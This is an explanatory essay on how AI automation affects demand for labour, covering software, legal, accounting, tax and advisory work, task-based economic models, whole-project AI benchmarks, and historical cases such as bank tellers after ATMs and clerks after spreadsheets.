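People still review the code and decide what to release, and that work has not sped up nearly as much as writing the code. The estimated effect on headcount depends heavily on how output is measured. If customers wanted the same number of releases as before, firms could manage with 23 per cent fewer developers. Measuring output by commits instead would put the figure at 64 per cent.

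Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps attracted almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether users need more time to find them. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) argues that quality hasn't dropped much, based on the apps developers send the site for review, though it acknowledges that the site may not see the worst ones.

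Phone apps are a hard test of the idea that cheaper software finds more users. Most are already free to download, so lower production costs can't reduce the price, and people have limited time to use them. Companies are more likely to have useful software projects they couldn't afford before, but Demirer and colleagues' data exclude most software that companies buy or write for their own use.

The evidence on whether companies are replacing purchased software with their own is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32 per cent of respondents said that their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let it make what it needed. Yet packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while the share that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to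 13.3 per cent. National accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the measured total would not rise if a team wrote twice as much for the same pay.

When companies build their own software, the total amount of software can rise even as developers at software companies have less work. A vendor spreads the cost of one program over thousands of customers, but a customer who builds a replacement needs only the few functions it uses. It is unclear how much of developers' work this displaces. In a 2026 survey of developers, 18.6 per cent of those who build software in-house said they were replacing a paid vendor, and most were writing small scripts or tools for their own teams.

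### Legal work

A person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, handle it alone or drop it. Cheaper legal help could bring in people who now drop their claims, and American court records contain signs of this unmet need. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) covers 89 federal court districts. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of civil cases in which someone represented themselves stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent from 2005 to 2022 and reached 16.8 per cent in 2025. The paper uses prisoners' petitions as a comparison because about nine in ten prisoners already represented themselves. Relative to those petitions, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. The researchers work for micro1, an AI company that publishes tests of legal AI.

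The rise was largest in cases where people have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26 per cent to 38 per cent. This is consistent with chatbots making drafting easier, although the timing alone can't prove it.

Most people who file cases themselves do not seem to be clients that lawyers lost. Between 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases rose by 86 per cent, and cases with lawyers on both sides rose by 21 per cent. Household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 per cent above its pre-pandemic trend after inflation, but it was already 9 per cent above in 2021, before ChatGPT. However, lawyers handled 3 per cent fewer cases in 2025 than in 2019, though many of the new self-filed cases probably create work for a lawyer on the opposing side.

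In social security appeals, by contrast, the share of people without a lawyer or other representative fell from 6.4 to 4.0 per cent. Representatives handle most of these appeals, and rules cap what they can charge. This suggests that when people can afford professional help, they tend to use it even if a chatbot is available.

Demand can stall when the saving does not reach customers, as in companies' legal work. In 2025, revenue at the 100 largest American law firms rose by 13 per cent and their hourly rates by about 9 per cent, but lawyers in a sample of 50 of those firms billed only 0.1 per cent more hours. Midsize firms, which charge much less, billed about 5 per cent more in the second half of the year. Zhang and colleagues suggest that as AI improves the service at cheaper firms, the clients who care most about price move their work there, and those who stay with expensive firms tolerate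 higher fees. Some clients also forbid their lawyers to use AI on sensitive matters, which limits the saving. But companies were already moving work to cheaper firms before AI, and a change in the mix of work can raise average rates even if no client pays more for the same thing.

Much of the demand for corporate lawyers depends on events that lawyers don't control, such as mergers, lawsuits and bankruptcies. By 2025, large firms billed 6 to 9 per cent more hours than in 2019 for corporate work, litigation and employment law, and 4 to 15 per cent fewer for tax, bankruptcy and patents. Most of that gap had appeared by 2022. Companies don't merge because contracts are cheaper to draft, but they may check more documents when checking costs less. Bessen notes that software for searching documents in lawsuits spread widely while the number of paralegals grew.

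### Accounting and audit

Burn-Murdoch counts accountants among the professionals whose tools made them more productive without reducing their numbers. The growth in accounting jobs doesn't show how strongly clients respond to price, because the economy and regulation also grew. Accountants sell several services, and demand for some of them has a natural limit.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have their accounts audited every year, and they won't buy a second audit if the fee falls. Audit work can grow only through more thorough checks, new rules, or smaller companies that choose an audit once they can afford one. Demand for advice on budgets, costs and investments has no such limit, since a client who pays for a forecast once a year might want one every month.

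An accounting practice that sells both required audits and advice needs strong growth in advice to keep its staff when AI raises productivity. Suppose half of its hours go to audits and half to advice, and AI raises output per hour by 25 per cent in both. Audits then take 20 per cent fewer hours, which frees a tenth of the staff. To keep everyone busy, the practice would have to sell 50 per cent more advice. If wages are its only cost and it passes the full saving on to clients, the price elasticity of demand for advice must be about 1.8, well above the usual break-even of 1.

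### Tax preparation

The number of tax returns depends on the number of taxpayers and on the rules about who has to file, so cheaper preparation can't increase it. Preparers can gain customers only among people who now do their own returns. If half of all taxpayers already pay for help, the number of paying customers can at most double, even at a price of zero. In that case, jobs must fall once each preparer handles more than twice as many returns as before.

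AI may reduce the number of customers for tax preparers by making it easier for people to file without help. Clients with complicated finances might still want more advice about the coming year, but that is a different service from preparing last year's return.

### Financial advice

Many people with modest savings have no financial adviser because their fees would not cover the adviser's time. Suppose an adviser charges 1 per cent of a client's savings a year, spends ten hours a year on each client and needs to earn $200 an hour. Each client must then have at least $200,000 in savings. If AI cuts the time to two hours, the minimum falls to $40,000.

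Advisers would need five times as many clients to fill the same hours. They could find them only if enough people with between $40,000 and $200,000 to invest would rather pay an adviser than ask a chatbot. Existing clients would add little demand, because each has only one set of savings to manage. They may not even pay less, since the fee will stay at 1 per cent unless competitors force it down.

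### Measuring demand for services

Imas argues that the effect of AI on a job depends mainly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices and on how many different tasks the job contains. Scores of a job's exposure to AI include neither factor. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that he has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. Official figures show how many people work in an industry but not why that number changed. Economists are now trying alternatives such as data scraped from websites and regular interviews with workers.

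To measure the elasticity of demand, economists need to know what customers paid and how much they bought, not just the number of jobs. For cotton, they can use dollars and yards. A law firm's bill lists hours, so if AI halves the hours needed for a contract, the records will show less legal work even though the client received just as much.

To measure how demand responds to price, researchers also need the price to change for some reason other than demand. Law firms raise their rates when clients are queuing, so a simple comparison could suggest that clients want more legal work because it costs more. Anthropic (2025) had a similar problem when it studied customers who use its models through its programming interface and pay by the amount of text processed. Tasks that cost 1 per cent more were about 3 per cent more common, but among otherwise similar tasks, a 1 per cent higher cost went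 with 0.29 per cent less use. By that estimate, which Anthropic calls preliminary, a 10 per cent price cut would raise use by only about 3 per cent. The estimate covers demand for AI itself, and it comes from comparing different tasks, so customers might respond differently if the price of every task fell.

An elasticity estimate for a professional service would also go out of date. In the analysts' report example, the elasticity halves each time the price halves, so a 2026 estimate could be badly wrong by 2030 if AI keeps cutting the cost of the work.

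## Speeding up a job compared with replacing it

The break-even calculations all assumed that extra orders need some human work. Bessen notes that his argument no longer applies once machines do an entire job, because demand for what the job produces then stops affecting employment in it.

Two inputs are complements if a fall in the price of one makes firms want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. AI can substitute for the hours an analyst spends drafting and complement the hours the same analyst spends judging drafts, because there are more drafts to judge. For the job as a whole, AI is a complement if firms end up employing more analysts and a substitute if they employ fewer.

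### Half the work, nine-tenths of it, and all of it

An analyst who writes ten reports in a 160-hour month spends 16 hours on each. Suppose AI does part of that work for free, analysts' pay is the only cost, and clients receive the whole saving. The last column of the table is based on the clients from the earlier example, who have about 7,400 possible uses for a report each month.

| Share of the work AI does | Analyst hours per report | Analysts needed for 1,000 reports | Reports needed to employ 100 analysts | Analysts employed, given these clients |
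|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 8 | 50 | 2,000 | 136 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 10 | 10,000 | 60 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 1 | 100,000 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

When AI does 90 per cent of the work, the firm sells six times as many reports as at the start and still loses 40 of its 100 analysts. To keep them all, it would have to sell 10,000 reports a month, more than these clients would take even if reports were free.

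Free AI is also the most favourable case for jobs because it lets the price fall furthest. If AI costs half as much as the pay it replaces, as in J.P. Morgan's scenario, a report costs $600 with half the work automated and $440 with nine-tenths automated. Keeping 100 analysts would then require a price elasticity of about 2.4 in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

Improvements in AI matter more when it already does most of a job. Raising its share of the work from 50 to 55 per cent cuts the human time in each report by a tenth, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent cuts that time by half.

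### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The standard framework comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes the product cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines add work (the reinstatement effect).

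The balance between displacement and productivity depends on how much cheaper AI is than the workers it replaces. If AI does half the work on a report but costs 95 per cent of the pay it replaces, the price falls from $800 to $780, clients with a price elasticity of 2 buy 5 per cent more reports, and a firm that had 100 analysts needs 53. If the same AI were free, the price would halve and the firm would need 200. Economists call technology that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces "so-so" automation. It is worse for jobs than technology that is much cheaper, and Fofanah's simulated labour market showed the same pattern.

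New tasks are the hardest part to forecast. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from industry data that employment grew slowly in the three decades before 2019 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks added less work and productivity grew more slowly than before. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that American statistical agencies had no category for web designers before 1990 or for data scientists before 2018. They also warn that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those whose expertise has lost its value; factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers.

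The reinstatement effect adds jobs only if people are better than machines at the new tasks. Suppose automating half the old work leaves eight hours of work per report, and checking the software's sources adds two. Producing 1,000 reports then takes 63 analysts instead of 50. If AI learns to check sources too, the 13 extra jobs aren't created.

### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

Most exposure scores add up the tasks AI can do as if each were separate. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead assumes that the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory that one bad step can ruin a product, just as the failure of a rubber O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

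In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and a task's quality rises in proportion to the time spent on it. Suppose a report consists of four tasks (gathering data, calculating, judging and explaining) and an analyst spends four hours on each, at a quality of 1. The report's value is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 1. If AI gathers the data and calculates at the same quality, the analyst can spend eight hours on each of the other two tasks. This doubles their quality and raises the report's value to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2, or 4. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

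The AI does not have to be as good as the analyst. Let *θ* be the quality of its work relative to the analyst's old quality, and suppose it takes over *k* of *n* tasks. Following the version of the model that Imas sets out, the value of the output rises if

*θ*^*k* × (*n* ÷ (*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*) > 1.

With *θ* at 0.6, automating two of the four tasks raises the value of the report to 1.44, but automating three lowers it to 0.86. An exposure score would count all three tasks equally. The model also implies that firms may adopt AI in sudden, large steps even when AI improves gradually, because automating one task changes the return on automating the rest.

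Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a worker's income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable, and that the usual exposure scores overstate displacement in jobs like this. Both results depend on extra attention continuing to improve the work and on clients paying for the improvement. It is generous to assume that a report becomes four times as valuable when its author spends twice as long on judgement and explanation. If clients want only the old quality, an analyst can finish each report in eight hours, and the firm is back to 50 analysts for 1,000 reports.

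### Expert and routine tasks

The effect of AI on a job depends on which tasks it takes over as well as how many. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows that computers automated much of the work of two clerical occupations after 1980, with opposite results.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
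| Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay after inflation, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with problems that require training. Fewer people qualified for the job, and those who did earned more. Scanners and stock systems took over the skilled part of inventory clerks' work, pricing and tracking, and left them with counting and shelving. More people could then do the job, so employment grew and pay fell.

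Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They scored each task's expertise by the rarity and specialisation of the words in its official description, then compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018. Where the expertise required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. An overall loss of tasks, whichever they were, was associated with lower employment.

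In the analyst example, if the elasticity is 1, clients go on spending $800,000 a month. If AI takes over the routine half of the job and the firm has to pay $12,000 a month for people who can do the rest, it employs 67 analysts. If AI takes over the expert half and pay falls to $6,000, it employs 133. Recent graduates lose in the first case, because they used to do the routine half, and gain in the second.

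Two assumptions limit what the theory explains about AI. The first is that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, so productivity gains can never saturate it. Autor and Thompson acknowledge saturation as another plausible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, since businesses may have had all the bookkeeping they needed. The second is that people in the occupation must still do whatever tasks remain. *Beyond Job Displacement* considers a second future, in which machines are better and cheaper than human experts generally. The main problem would then be how to distribute income when most people can no longer earn much by working.

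### Which tasks a firm can split off

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) classify jobs by how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. If separation is easy, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over the task, the human part of the job shrinks, and jobs disappear if demand is inelastic enough. If separation is hard, the job is a strong bundle, and AI helps the worker without replacing them.

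In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes travel agents as a weak bundle because customers could easily book a flight without them. Travel agent employment is now more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents moved into planning expensive trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano's example of a strong bundle is accountants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants to grow by 5 per cent by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6 per cent.

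Garicano gives three reasons why bundles hold together:

- **Unpredictable requests.** A routine customer call may turn into a difficult one. A manager at a customer-service firm in Hangzhou, which has used its own AI model for two years, said that switching constantly between AI and people would cost too much.
- **Learning from one task to the next.** A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
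- **Responsibility.** If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, clients and regulators want someone to blame.

The first two reasons weaken as AI improves. Switching between AI and people is a drawback only while AI can't handle the difficult calls, and an AI that reads the patient's notes and talks to the patient gets the same benefit as the radiologist. Responsibility is more durable because it depends on law and custom. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle gain legal standing but points out that courts, licences and company registers took centuries to develop for people.

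But responsibility protects the role more than the number of people in it. A bank can require an accountant's signature on every audit without limiting how many audits each accountant signs. If AI does enough of the preparation for one accountant to sign three times as many, the same number of audits needs only a third as many accountants, even though the tasks stay bundled in one job. Junior staff may not be protected at all. According to Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), rules that protect a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert one that used to do the automated task.

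### Doing the work and checking it

In these theories, much of the work left to people is checking. The central distinction in *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) is between the two kinds of work in its title. Execution means producing a first version, such as a draft, a calculation or a piece of code. Evaluation means deciding whether that version is correct and fit for use. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Joshua Gans of the O-ring model.)

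Gan's model assumes that a fixed share of evaluation always stays with people, because someone has to certify the result and be liable for it. Human work per unit of output is then

*e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *r*,

where *e* is the share of the job that is execution, *s* is how much of the execution people still do, and *r* is the share of evaluation that stays human. Suppose 12 of the 16 hours in a report are execution, and half of the evaluation has to stay human. An AI that did everything else would leave two hours per report. Each analyst could handle 80 reports a month, and 1,000 reports would need 13 analysts. Demand still matters at that point, because every additional 80 reports create a job. If *r* were zero, it would not.

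The value of *r* is an assumption of the model, and it may fall as AI takes on longer stretches of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) analyses chains of tasks that AI completes in sequence, with the worker verifying only the end point. If AI prepares a report in eight steps, an analyst who spends half an hour checking each step needs four hours, while one who spends an hour checking only the finished report needs one. The human share falls by three-quarters even though the AI is no better at any step, provided the analyst trusts the earlier steps.

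To measure execution, Gan had AI models score all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. On a random sample of 200, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four people's ratings, although the four often disagreed. White-collar occupations with more execution have had slower employment growth in every period since 2012, as the model would predict. But the gap did not widen detectably after 2022, and it is mostly between broad families of occupations rather than within them. Much of the gap must have a cause that predates ChatGPT.

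Faster drafting can also produce more work than evaluators can check. If software can check a fifth of drafts and staff have time for half of the rest, 60 per cent get checked. If the number of drafts doubles, the share falls to 40 per cent unless the firm hires more evaluators. A firm that stops hiring juniors may also run short of evaluators years later, because people learn to evaluate by doing the work and making mistakes. Gan has not tested this prediction, and nobody can until the juniors who weren't hired would have become senior.

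### The last ten per cent

On 5 May 2026 Amodei, who had forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, made a more hopeful argument. Speaking beside Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei credited Imas and Slok for this argument. Amodei also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause "this big disruption". In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

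The remark describes how people who still have jobs will spend their time, but not how many people will have jobs. If everyone becomes ten times as productive, keeping them all employed requires ten times as much output, which is the 10,000 reports in the table.

Ten times is also the most that automating 90 per cent of a job can achieve. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work and the human time on that share falls by a factor of *f*, then

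overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *f*).

Suppose analysts spend a tenth of the time they save checking the AI's output. Then *p* is 0.9, *f* is 10 and the speed-up is about 5.3. Each report takes about three hours instead of 1.6. Because checking slows the work, demand has to grow only about fivefold, rather than tenfold, to keep everyone employed.

Joshua Gans examines the remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a July 2026 guest post for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation in Washington. He compares two lawyers. One stops reviewing routine documents and spends the time on strategy, so the service improves, the price falls and more clients come. The other has less legal work to do, and the firm needs fewer lawyers. Gans thinks the outcome depends on whether the remaining tasks are bottlenecks that determine the quality of the whole service, and whether people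 use the freed time to do them better. He thinks it also depends on whether lower prices and better quality attract enough customers, and whether firms divide the surviving tasks among different specialists. He expects judgement to remain a bottleneck in medicine, management and professional services, and AI to displace clerical workers more directly.

By that test, Amodei's version holds only if several conditions are met at once. It holds for a while in jobs where a lot of useful work goes undone, but not for tax returns or required audits, because customers won't buy ten times as many.

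Even when it holds, the last 10 per cent becomes a more attractive target for automation. Imas gives the example of a $10 million investment to automate one task. Suppose the 100 analysts, who cost $800,000 a month, each do 20 equal tasks. At constant output, automating one task saves about $40,000 a month, so the investment takes 21 years to pay for itself. Now suppose AI already does 19 of the tasks and demand has grown so much that all 100 analysts still have jobs, spending their whole day on the remaining one. Automating it saves the full $800,000 a month, and the investment pays for itself in about a year. Gans adds that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker's contribution may be worth more but the firm also has a better alternative to paying for it. A job could therefore become steadily more productive and better paid until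 shortly before it disappears.

### One occupation in 271

Automation rarely eliminated whole occupations in the United States between 1950 and 2010. Bessen looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census. Most still existed in some form. Some had vanished because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation.

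The count is of occupations, so it shows that full automation was rare, not that automation eliminated few jobs. An occupation that lost 95 per cent of its workers would still count as surviving. American cloth mills lost about that share of their workers in roughly the same period.

Bessen expected automation to remain mostly partial for another ten or twenty years because, when he wrote, AI that beat people at some tasks failed badly at others. He did not forecast further ahead because demand might become saturated and AI might eventually replace many more occupations completely. According to Autor and Thompson, earlier machines left part of almost every job to people partly because engineers, until recently, had to write explicit rules for them, and nobody can write down the rules for tasks such as making a persuasive argument. Modern AI learns from examples, as people do, so this constraint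 no longer applies in the same way.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that no job in O\*NET has all of its tasks handled by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That fits Bessen's pattern, but it is a weak test, because a job would meet it even if people did only 1 per cent of the work. At that point, the firm in the table employs seven analysts.

### Whole projects

A better test of full automation is whether AI can deliver finished work that a customer would otherwise have paid a person for. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of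 41.3 per cent for the model, about twice the score of its own Claude Opus 5.5 and of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An AI that succeeds on 41.3 per cent of projects saves less than 41.3 per cent of the work, because someone has to check which projects succeeded. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's version takes one, and the person starts from scratch if it isn't good enough. A hundred projects would take 1,000 hours without AI. With AI, they would take 100 hours of checking and about 587 hours of redoing failed projects, a saving of about 31 per cent.

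| Projects AI completes well enough | Hours checking | Hours redoing | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100 | 975 | 1,075 |
| 41.3% | 100 | 587 | 687 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

On these assumptions, using AI for whole projects wasted time in October 2025 and saved nearly a third of the time 13 months later. Clients would then have to order about 46 per cent more projects to keep the same freelancers busy. In the last row, the remaining 10 per cent is all checking. Freelancers keep that work only as long as clients want a person to look at the projects, and a client who has received a hundred good ones in a row may stop asking for it.

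Freelance projects are easier to automate than most jobs. They come with a written brief, arrive as files and rarely depend on what happened in earlier meetings, so in Garicano's terms they are weak bundles. An agent that can complete two-fifths of them can't necessarily do two-fifths of the jobs in a bank. The index is a better guide to the prospects of freelancers who sell such projects and of office workers whose jobs consist mostly of similar work.

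Demand for freelance work has already shifted away from some tasks that people often do with ChatGPT. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients post on the freelance site Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing, one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Video and animation, which people seldom do in ChatGPT, gained share. This pattern of substitution holds in 43 of the 63 categories. Postings that involve AI also have fixed-price budgets about 52 per cent higher than similar postings that don't, and they combine tasks that clients used to buy separately.

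The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers are complements. Their figures mostly describe shares of the market, and a category can gain share while its number of postings falls. Most of their data also predate the jump in the index. In early 2025, clients had good reason to pay a person for a finished video or a working app, because AI could rarely produce one. That reason is weaker now. Bessen's record is a poor guide to self-contained digital work, where AI's share of finished projects rose sixteenfold in 13 months. It is a better guide to jobs in which someone has to handle unpredictable requests, settle disputes between colleagues and take the blame, although AI may still greatly reduce the number of people those jobs need.

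## What automation did to clerical jobs

Banks, accounting departments and telephone companies automated a great deal of clerical work long before AI could generate text, and call centres are now doing the same with chatbots. Some of these cases are old enough to show how employment changed from start to finish. Economists who studied them partway through often drew conclusions that stopped being true a few years later.

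### Bank tellers and cash machines

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. According to Oks, a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. Customers were wary at first. When Citibank spent $50 million on machines in 1977, most people at one branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller. Craig (1997) reported in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, that Americans were making 3.5 billion cash-machine transactions a year by 1985 and 10 billion by 1995.

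The usual explanation for why ATMs did not eliminate bank tellers comes from Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other products. Politicians and economists have since repeatedly cited this account as evidence that automation creates work.

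Bessen's figures imply that new bank branches made up for most, but not all, of the teller jobs lost to cash machines. If each branch has 13 tellers instead of 20 and there are 43 per cent more branches, 93 tellers remain for every 100 at the start. Keeping all 100 would have taken 54 per cent more branches. Without new branches, the machines could have removed 35 tellers in every 100. The new branches offset about 28 of those losses, a rebound of 80 per cent. That is large, but too small to be the classic Jevons effect Oks describes, which requires a rebound of more than 100 per cent.

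National teller counts show when the growth happened. The figures for 1970 and 2010 come from the University of Michigan's Ford School, those for 1985 and 2002 from the economics blog econlife (2015), and the last from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sources may define tellers differently, so only the large changes are meaningful.

| Year | Tellers in the United States | Cash machines and branches |
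|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 | Cash machines were a novelty |
| 1985 | 500,000 | 60,000 cash machines |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 352,000 cash machines |
| 2010 | About 600,000 | Branches at their peak of more than 90,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | Roughly 20,000 fewer branches than at the peak |

About two-thirds of the growth in American bank teller jobs between 1970 and 2010 came before 1985, while ATMs were still fairly rare. Over the next 17 years, the number of ATMs rose almost sixfold and the number of tellers rose by 5 per cent, while total American employment grew by more than a quarter. ATMs therefore probably slowed the growth in teller jobs.

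Total bank employment peaked at 1.5 million in 1989 and was more than 6 per cent lower by 1996, although banks' assets grew by 15 per cent after inflation between 1988 and 1995. Output per worker, measured crudely by assets, rose by about 22 per cent. Craig attributed the job losses to technology because demand was rising and mergers, other things being equal, had reduced employment by only 1 or 2 per cent. At the time, some analysts expected banks to cut another fifth of their staff by the end of the following decade. The number of full-time tellers instead rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a table of official survey data.

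#### Deregulation

Deregulation gave banks another reason to open branches. For most of the twentieth century, American law restricted where a bank could have branches, and governments loosened those rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, attribute the long expansion in branches to deregulation and the mergers that followed, not to cash machines.

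The effects of lower branch costs and deregulation are hard to separate, partly because the law did not treat a cash machine as a branch. Banks could therefore put machines where they were not allowed to open branches, so the old rules encouraged automation too. If lower branch costs caused all of the 43 per cent growth in branches, the machines eliminated seven in every 100 urban teller jobs. If deregulation caused half of the growth, the machines would have eliminated 21, and the rebound would have offset 40 per cent of the initial loss instead of 80. If deregulation caused all of it, the machines would have eliminated 35 and created no offsetting demand. Bessen's figures fit all three cases equally well.

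#### Mobile banking

In 2015, when Bessen's article appeared, the number of tellers was already falling. There were 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 264,000 in 2015 and 163,000 in 2023, followed by a small recovery to 183,000 in 2025. (The Bureau's total of 339,200 is much higher because it includes part-time staff.)

Oks attributes the loss of bank teller jobs to the iPhone. Cash machines took over some branch transactions, but customers still visited, so it was worth having staff there to sell to them. Once people could pay bills and deposit cheques by phone, many had no reason to come in. In the terms of Bessen's model, phone banking was a close substitute for visiting a branch, and making branches cheaper to run could no longer attract enough customers to preserve those jobs.

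The timing of the fall in teller jobs after 2010 fits the spread of mobile banking. Cash machines had been widespread for years by then, and the financial crisis can't explain much of the fall, because there were almost as many full-time tellers in 2010 as in 2007. The location of branch closures also fits. Narayanan and colleagues found that in the most recent period banks closed about 5 per cent of branches a year in areas where depositors move their money for better interest rates, and under 2 per cent where they don't. Depositors who move their money tend to be younger and better educated, and they took up mobile banking early.

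Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022) used a more direct test in *Bank Competition amid Digital Disruption* and found a much smaller number. They followed the spread of 3G mobile networks across American counties. Because networks might have arrived first where banks were about to close branches anyway, they also used the frequency of lightning, which slows network construction, to isolate the effect of coverage. Going from no 3G to full coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.3 per cent. Nationally, the number of branches fell by about 22 per cent from its peak.

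This doesn't refute Oks, because a comparison between counties misses anything that affects all of them at once. A bank that launches a good app can close branches everywhere, including in counties that had 3G years earlier. But the strongest causal estimate accounts for only a small part of the decline. The pandemic also contributed, with more than 4,000 branches closing in 2020.

Branch closures account for less than half of the lost jobs. If branches fell by 22 per cent and full-time tellers by 51 per cent between 2010 and 2023, the number of full-time tellers per branch fell by about 37 per cent, roughly as much as in the whole period Bessen described. This time the number of branches did not grow to offset the loss. The Bureau expects the number of tellers to fall another 13 per cent by 2035, because more branches will close and video kiosks will let one teller serve customers in several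 places.

#### Where bank staff went

Craig used a government household survey to see what happened to people who had worked mainly in banking the year before. On average between 1988 and 1996, 78 per cent were still in banking, 13.5 per cent worked in other industries, about 2 per cent were unemployed and 6 per cent were no longer looking for work. Roughly a fifth of bank workers left each year, while the number of jobs shrank by about 1 per cent a year, so banks could reduce headcount mostly by not replacing everyone who left.

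A small group suffered much of the harm. More than half of the unemployed bankers had been out of work for at least 26 weeks. The survey doesn't show what the 13.5 per cent earned in their new jobs.

### Bookkeepers and spreadsheets

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Until then, changing one assumption in a budget usually meant that a clerk had to recalculate every total that depended on it. The spreadsheet was one step in a longer process. Bessen notes that businesses had used computers for accounting since the 1950s.

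According to Autor and Thompson, the United States lost about half a million accounting clerk jobs between 1980 and 2018. Meanwhile, the number of accountants and auditors grew from about a million in the early 1980s to more than 1.5 million in 2022, and the number of financial analysts also grew.

Automation may simply have moved work from clerks to analysts. Suppose a company's managers ask for five versions of next year's budget. An analyst spends an hour thinking about each one, and a clerk spends four hours on the arithmetic, for a total of 25 hours. With a spreadsheet, the analyst can do the arithmetic in a quarter of an hour. Because each version now takes an hour and a quarter instead of five hours, the managers ask for 20, which takes the analyst 25 hours.

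| | Before the spreadsheet | After |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the budget | 5 | 20 |
| Clerk's hours | 20 | 0 |
| Analyst's hours | 5 | 25 |
| Total hours | 25 | 25 |

Demand for budgets grew fourfold, which kept total hours the same. The company now needs five times as much analyst time and no clerk time. A study would therefore show that spreadsheets created jobs if it covered only analysts, and that they eliminated jobs if it covered only clerks.

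Real data can't show how close this is to what happened, because nobody counts budgets, forecasts and ledgers. But there is some indirect evidence.
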